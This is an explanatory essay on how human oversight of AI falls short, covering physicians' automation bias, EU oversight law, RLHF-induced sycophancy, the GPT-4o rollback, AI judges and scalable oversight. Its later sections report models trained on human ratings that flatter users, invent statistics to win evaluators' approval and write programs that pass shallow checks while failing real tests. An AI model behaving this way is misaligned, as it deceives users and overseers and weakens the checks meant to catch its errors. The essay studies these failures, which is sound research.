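*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians treat diagnostic advice differently when it is labelled as coming from an AI. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label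 made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much.

That favours Zwaan and colleagues. But Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found a setting where the label did matter. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and attributed the mark either to a colleague or to an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

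When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. Labelling the mark as an AI's increased that distance by about 0.30 points, or 22%, after statistical adjustment, though the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points. When the mark was too generous, the label had no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

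The 1.39 points seem more important than the 0.30. Even with no AI involved and the information they needed on the screen, teachers gave final marks that differed from the fair mark by nearly half of the original three-point error. So people appear to defer to whatever answer they are given, and sometimes defer more when it is labelled as coming from an AI. However, each teacher marked only one exercise, in an online survey, and physicians may behave differently.

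The objection doesn't make physicians a more reliable safeguard, since an error they miss gets through whatever the cause, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If physicians tend to go along with any suggestion, a course on the weaknesses of AI can do little to help, and a hospital might do better to change the point at which they see the AI's suggestion.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

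One such technique, cognitive forcing, requires the physician to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI cannot influence the physician's first look at the evidence. It should help whether the problem comes from machine advice in particular or from advice in general. It would also make the physician's errors more independent of the AI's.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. One group answered before seeing the AI's answer, a method called cognitive forcing. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about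 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Cognitive forcing did not improve performance. In the final block, the group that answered first got 52% right, and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%.

Every AI suggestion in that block was wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting it. Their accuracy was 58%, so they rejected the AI's answer more often than not, but far from reliably.

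Suppose a physician would reach the right answer unaided with probability *u*, and would then give it up for the AI's wrong answer with probability *s*. When the AI is wrong, and leaving aside the odd case where bad advice prompts a good idea, the physician is right with probability

*u* × (1 − *s*).

With *u* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.25, that comes to 0.60. Cognitive forcing can reduce *s*, but even at *s* = 0 the physician is right only 80% of the time, because the technique can't help someone who would have got the case wrong anyway.

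Low *u* may partly explain the heart-sound result. In the final block the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which probably made the sounds harder to classify with or without an AI. Comparing the first and final answers of the group that answered first would show how much each factor contributed. With 48 physicians split between two groups, some of the gap between 52% and 65% may also be due to chance. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

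Even so, the result means hospitals can't simply assume that having physicians answer first helps. The practice takes physicians' time on every case, so a hospital that requires it now has a reason to check whether it has any benefit.

Physicians can also fail to learn from feedback that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classed half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. But in both classes, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome straight after deciding whether to treat, yet they generally went on trusting the classification. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise that too.

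### When physicians and AI do better together

Physicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. At the start of the heart-sound experiment, they were right about 81% of the time, while the AI advising them was right 90% of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

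Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Suppose that whenever the two disagree, the physician adopts the AI's answer with probability *s*, whether or not it is right. Switching gains some of the cases that only the AI would get right and loses some that only the physician would get right. The difference between those two shares of cases is *p* − *u*, so the physician's final accuracy is

*u* + *s*(*p* − *u*).

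This always lies between *u* and *p*. A physician who can't tell good advice from bad will therefore never do better with the model than the better of the two would alone, however different their errors are. As a rough illustration, the 2024 scores fit the formula if physicians took the model's answer in one of every eight disagreements.

Complementarity, where physician and AI together outperform either alone, requires physicians to accept good advice more readily than bad. Suppose the physician alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, including 15% where only the AI is right and leaving 5% where only the physician is. A physician who accepts 90% of the AI's useful corrections and 20% of its harmful ones will be right in 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 92.5% of cases. A physician who accepts half of each will be right in 85%, which is worse than the AI alone.

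Physicians seldom seem to improve on an AI's diagnosis by checking it. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone or the better of the two.

Vinas and colleagues cite some exceptions, health studies in which people and AI together did better than either alone, but add that such results usually come from AI with low error rates. In one of these studies, Zöller and colleagues (2025) pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models, and the mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. A fixed rule combined the answers, so no physician had to decide whether to believe the AI.

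A physician who has to decide on a diagnosis needs some sign of when to doubt the AI's suggestion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomized 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six cases with or without a behavioral nudge, a prompt meant to change how people decide without taking away any choice. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases. Physicians given the nudge saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating for each suggestion, shown with a colored traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

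Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in each. A rating for each case can help physicians tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, whereas cognitive forcing encourages them to keep their own answer in both situations.

The method may work less well than this result suggests, because the researchers planted the errors. Three other models had no particular reason to make those mistakes, but they might well make the ones that ChatGPT makes by itself. The traffic light is also an automated monitor whose warnings take effect only if a physician heeds them. A hospital could instead have the software withhold any suggestion rated red, but false alarms would then block some good advice.

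### Loss of skill

If relying on AI makes physicians worse at diagnosis, *u* falls and the safeguard weakens, even if they remain as sceptical as before. Bainbridge expected automation in general to have this effect.

The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a physician searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the physicians were exposed to such a system. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which physicians found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop.

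A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced physicians found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced physicians did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment their final rate did not differ significantly from their initial one.

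The two studies conflict more than their headlines suggest. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that AI exposure multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69. Pedersen and colleagues' intervals for the change after AI have lower bounds of 0.76 for experienced physicians and 0.79 for the others, so their data are hard to reconcile with such a large fall. But they counted polyps, not adenomas, and three of the less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also disputes the concern about deskilling.

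Some loss of skill might be worth accepting while the AI works. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, physicians found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. A gain of that size would more than make up for the loss in Budzyń's study, but not if the AI was unavailable or started missing adenomas, which are the cases human review is meant to cover.

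### What European law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

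*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that hospitals must appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to The National Law Review.

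Ben Green criticizes rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. The rules then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the person overseeing it may take the blame for its errors. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

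The medical trials support Green on the main point. Qazi's physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Awareness has some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the rest. But someone who knows that an AI makes mistakes may still not recognise one in the patient at hand. Still, Qazi's physicians apparently got more than half of the cases with planted errors right, so it is too strong to say that people "lack" this ability. It varies a good deal with the task, the person and what is on the screen.

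Defenders of oversight rules can reply that this variation is a reason to design oversight well and test it. Testing will need new methods. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement that oversight be effective. Neely proposes mixing known errors into reviewers' ordinary work, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. Credentials would be a poor substitute for such a test. In Gaube's study, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of bad advice and another 28% got both of those cases wrong. None of the characteristics measured in the study predicted who would be misled.

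The test is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches more than 90% of planted errors, a hospital would need to see the reviewer catch 29 in a row. At one planted error per hundred cases, that takes 2,900 cases, and someone has to correct every planted error before it affects a patient's treatment. A hospital could pool its reviewers' results to finish sooner, but it would then learn only their average catch rate.

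Green's proposal also requires evidence that oversight works, so he and his critics may disagree mainly about what to do when the evidence is bad. Nicholson Price, an American legal scholar, would rely less on the physician from the start. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he urges the US Food and Drug Administration to have medical AI tested with minimal supervision by clinicians. He also wants experts to audit random samples of its work once it is on the market. An auditor can spend more time on each case than a busy physician, but finds a mistake only after a patient has been exposed to it.

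## Training on human ratings, and on AI ratings in their place

If most of the people who rate a language model's answers during training make the same mistake, it can affect every answer the finished model gives, whereas a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis harms one patient. The raters don't approve the answers that users see, and nobody reads all of those answers afterwards to catch the mistake.

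The mistake researchers have studied most is a preference for agreement. Many suspect it causes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong.

### How votes become a score

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training, and then to imitate example conversations, called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. It has three steps:

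1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, to predict which answers people pick.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The third step needs far more ratings than people could supply, so the reward model predicts how people would rate answers that no one has read.

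Most reward models use a formula known as Bradley-Terry. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The formula also works backwards. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

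Suppose every rater prefers the better of two answers, but a faulty website records 20% of the votes wrongly. The better answer gets 80% of the recorded votes, so it still scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. Such errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the votes.

Suppose the website works, but 60% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one. The wrong answer scores higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and more votes make it more likely to win. It wins a majority 68% of the time with 5 votes, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. With the faulty website, by contrast, 25 votes pick the better answer more than 99.9% of the time.

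In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when raters' preference for agreeing answers carries over into the scores. If the formula fits the votes, this depends on the average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. A few lopsided pairs can therefore outweigh many close ones. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer on nine pairs out of ten, but 99% reject it on the tenth, the average is about −0.09 and the correcting answers score higher. A developer may therefore gain more from a few cases where nearly everyone can see that the agreeing answer is wrong than from thousands of extra votes on pairs that divide raters closely.

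### What training does to a small preference

A 60–40 preference sounds mild, and in a single review it would be. Training makes it much stronger. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(*β r*),

where *β* measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. With only two possible answers and a score gap of ln 1.5, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5 to the power *β*. A model that originally flattered 10% of the time would do so 14% of the time at *β* = 1, 46% at *β* = 5 and 87% at *β* = 10. The raters' preference is 60–40 throughout.

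The same pressure favours any flaw that raters fail to notice. If one in a hundred of a model's answers contains a mistake that makes it impressive enough to outscore every sound answer, a reviewer who reads one answer has a 1% chance of seeing a flawed one. Software that generates a hundred answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a flawed answer 63% of the time. A tired developer approves whatever dangerous command the agent happens to issue, but training tries huge numbers of answers and reinforces the ones that score well, so flaws that raters miss become more common and those they catch become rarer.

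Training on ratings has very little flattery to amplify if the original model almost never gives flattering answers. When the scores favour correction, the same training makes the model correct users more often.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the rest, the same procedure made sycophancy less common. Correction scored higher on most questions, but training on these reward models would still have taught a model to confirm a large minority of the users' misconceptions.

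### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

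The weight given to each signal can determine which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 0.41 higher. If the thumbs data has half weight, the flattering answer gains only about 0.20 from it, so the honest answer has the higher total. At full weight, the flattering answer does. A developer can therefore reverse a model's behaviour by changing the weights, without any rater changing their mind.

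OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before it released the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured it. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reaction, and later said this was "the wrong call".

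The A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs data because both largely measured whether users liked the answers, so the tests' errors were correlated with the ones that had gone into training. The testers used a different standard and were closer to the truth. It is easy to side with them in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how many good updates it would delay by always deferring to them.

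The company finally caught the error by monitoring early use over a single weekend. This was easier because anyone could see the flattery by typing a few messages. A model that had learned to hide gaps in its medical advice might have stayed in use much longer. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and will let concerns about the model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

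Users who press a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions, which may make them especially poor judges. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, because the person who wrote the prompt shares the misconception that the answer should correct.

People also seem to like being agreed with even when it does them no good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. As Mitchell and colleagues note, people nevertheless prefer such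 models and trust them more. A company that trains on its customers' approval is therefore relying on people to correct an error that they like.

### When training makes the evaluator worse

RLHF may train an AI to get errors past the people who evaluate it. The AI that a physician or developer checks was not trained to do this, though the checker's miss rate may depend on fatigue or on what is on the screen. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of RLHF on human evaluators.

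The experiments used two tasks and models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

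| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward imitating how evaluators test code | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

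The answers themselves barely became more correct. With the first reward model, evaluators' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Evaluators tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and with programs they took slightly longer after its training and wrote slightly more tests.

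The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. Its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators ran a few tests instead, which the programs passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its fault was easy to find.

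This is worse than the strong form of the claim implies. With the first reward model, evaluators would have stopped 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after it, so a safety measure that depended on them would have become less reliable.

The programming result is a little less direct than the others, because Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. They had watched evaluators check programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). An expert without the three- and ten-minute limits would presumably have caught more errors, but in practice ratings often come from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each.

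Wen and colleagues also trained the models on actual correctness. The answers improved, and evaluators approved far fewer of the wrong ones. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately sabotaged, but it was little better than guessing on the models trained on human ratings.

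### How much of sycophancy comes from raters

Wen and colleagues showed that training on human verdicts can produce models that mislead people. Whether such training also explains the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots is a separate question, and several studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the usual explanation is too simple. According to that explanation, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats, raters prefer answers that affirm their views, and training amplifies the preference.

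In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the preference in three sets of human votes. They used an AI grader to assess how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Set of votes | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
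| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets, close to the 60% in the example above. This was often the right choice, because many of the users' claims were true. The sets differ sharply in the worrying cases, where the user was wrong. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment the difference was −2.3 points, so raters slightly favoured the answer that pushed back.

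Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so its large margin fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A preference that changes this much from one group of raters to another can't be a fixed limit of human cognition, and a developer can choose who rates and what they are asked. Even training on the less biased votes carries a risk. If most users' claims in the data are true, a model may learn that agreeing with users is rewarded in general.

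In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after the preference stage. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

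The votes in their data did lean towards sycophancy. For all three models, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as training on the votes, and it included the individual datasets that activated the pattern most.

This is stronger evidence that the bias in these models did not come from the preference stage than that it did not come from human raters. AI companies' leading models wrote many of the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning, and those models had already been through preference training. Some of the raters' bias could have come in through those conversations, and Yang and colleagues could not trace it. Their three models are also much smaller than the ones most people use.

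Part of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from treating two behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included somebody's wrong answer, even models with only pre-training moved towards it, and they moved further if it came from a professor than from someone unreliable. When the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the pre-trained models mostly kept their answer. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than the pre-trained model it came from.

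Deferring to a professor is often sensible, and a model could learn it from ordinary human writing. Giving in to an objection that adds no new information is harder to justify. This second habit arises in the later training that developers design, but that training includes both example conversations and preferences, so raters are only one possible source.

Some sycophancy arises without further training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. OpenAI had also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases.

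It isn't clear whether sycophancy is declining. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which users put 38 models under social pressure, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. But a Russian press report, Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (2026), describes a Stanford study that repeated the original tests for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 newer models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. Companies may have fixed crude cases, such as false arithmetic, sooner than subtle ones.

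### Letting a model do the rating

If human raters are the weak point, a developer can replace them. Anthropic introduced a method for this, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The developers write a list of principles in plain language, such as that an answer should not help anyone do something dangerous. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. These picks are used to train a reward model, as human votes would be.

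When an AI judge replaces the human raters, the formula for turning votes into scores stays the same, and training puts the same pressure on those scores. AI feedback therefore removes the raters' mistakes only if the judge doesn't make them too.

AI ratings are attractive partly for practical reasons. Like Anthropic's permission classifier, an AI judge doesn't tire, and it applies the same instructions to every pair. When developers find a fault in a principle, they can rewrite it and have the judge rate the whole dataset again, which few companies could afford to do with human raters. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, since such feedback need not inherit the biases of human raters.

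When AI does some or all of the rating, people still make decisions, but fewer of them and at different points. They choose the principles, and a mistake in one affects every comparison in which the AI judge applies it. They also choose or produce the data used to train the judge. If that data includes human writing and human votes, the judge may have learned people's preference for answers that agree with them. In the original version of Constitutional AI, AI rated only harmlessness, and people still rated helpfulness. People also decide which tests the finished model must pass. No judge, human or AI, would have stopped OpenAI from releasing its GPT-4o update if nobody had asked it to check for sycophancy.

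### A principle that goes wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much harm a badly worded principle can do. They started with a catalogue of 3,602 values that appear in conversations with AI and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

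They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, some with a judge that followed each set of instructions and others with a judge that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to follow the instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The average gap grew during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. The largest gap, 6.0 points, was for supportiveness.

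These effects are modest, considering that the researchers searched for the worst values. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. They also used only one model, far smaller than those in commercial use. But the gap was still growing when they stopped training, and commercial developers may train for longer.

The experiment also shows the best feature of written principles, which is that anyone who reads the instructions for social harmony can find and delete the sentence that causes the trouble. Human votes can't be checked and corrected this way. OpenAI could say only that its thumbs data had "likely" contributed to the flattery, and researchers still disagree about how much of sycophancy is due to human votes. Reading a page of instructions carefully is also much easier for a person than rating thousands of answers. In this experiment, nobody corrected the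 instructions before training because the purpose was to see what effect they would have.

An AI judge can prefer longer or more confident answers even if its instructions contain nothing objectionable. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that human raters who lack expertise use fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality, so training rewards the appearance of competence. An AI judge that learned from those raters could easily do the same, and rewording its instructions might not stop it.

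### Judging the judge

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for the grader they used to produce their results. Three of them labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements, and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers, or 92%. On another 99 difficult examples, labelled by five experts, it matched the experts' labels on 93%.

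That is good agreement, and probably better than two hurried raters would reach with each other. But agreement with people doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose human labels are correct 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and an AI judge agrees with 92% of them. If the judge disagrees only where the labels are wrong, it is correct 98% of the time. If it disagrees only where they are right, it is correct 82% of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether replacing people with this judge would improve or damage the training.

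A judge that always agreed with people would make the same errors they do, including systematic ones. So when developers select judges for agreement, they bring back the limit that AI feedback was meant to remove. They can partly avoid this by checking the judge against better labels than ordinary raters provide, such as labels from experts who have plenty of time. The labels in the Meta study are a small example, because the labellers discussed their disagreements instead of just voting. Such labels are expensive, but experts' limited time goes further in checking a judge than in rating answers directly, because a few hundred labels are enough to test a judge and training a model on human feedback takes far more.

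Even if a judge is right 98% of the time, training can exploit its errors. Whether those errors share a pattern matters more than how many there are. A model can learn little from scattered mistakes, but if the errors all occur where a confident tone hides a gap in the argument, it can learn to produce more arguments of that kind.

Using several AI judges helps less than it might seem, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their analysis of human votes with two other AI graders and again found a preference for agreement. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of the first grader, but it can't rule out a misconception that all three share. A judge can also share misconceptions with the model it is training, particularly if one company built both from similar data, and the judge won't catch errors that result from them. People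 from different professions and countries may at least make different mistakes.

Kazeev and Phan propose that the final standard for AI should be results that neither people's approval nor a model's can change, such as whether its forecasts come true and whether a treatment it recommends works. The further run by Wen and colleagues supports them, since training on actual correctness produced better answers that misled evaluators far less. However, results can take years, and somebody still has to decide which ones count. Kazeev and Phan also point out that a model trained only on outcomes could learn to lie for the user's benefit, such as by exaggerating how well a drug works so that the patient keeps taking it. They would therefore make honesty a fixed constraint that training may not trade away for a better result.

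## Human judges helped by AI

Constitutional AI deals with the limits of human raters by relying on them less, while scalable oversight keeps people as the judges and uses AI to help them judge better. Scalable oversight is the main reply to the claim that control inherits its overseers' limits. If AI help raises people's accuracy as fast as the work gets harder to judge, their unaided ability matters much less.

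The idea depends on mistakes being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer may never spot the one faulty line in a two-thousand-line program, but can probably see the fault once an AI points to the line and supplies an input that makes the program crash. But the AI can also be wrong, and the physicians in Qazi's trial did worse when AI suggestions contained errors. So the usefulness of AI help depends a good deal on how it affects people's judgment when the AI is mistaken.

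### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 items from eight datasets, using 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The raters judged whether a model was being deceptive, whether an agent's plan was dangerous, and which of two replies a user had preferred. They also answered questions of fact and reasoning. At least three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict.

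Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items. Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues then define two quantities:

- The opportunity is the share of items that the committee gets right and the AI gets wrong. Here it was 12.7%.
- The risk is the share that the committee gets wrong and the AI gets right. Here it was 15.5%.

A perfect selector, which takes the right answer whenever either source has it, would score the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Its gain over the better single source always equals the smaller of the two quantities. The sources' accuracies alone don't determine this gain, because combining two sources that are each right 65% of the time adds nothing if they fail on the same items.

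People and Sonnet were both wrong on the remaining 22% of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13% (0.375 × 0.347), so their errors overlap a good deal. The errors of two AI models overlap more. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A developer who already has Sonnet's answer would therefore learn more from a committee of people than from Gemini, although the committee and Gemini are about equally accurate.

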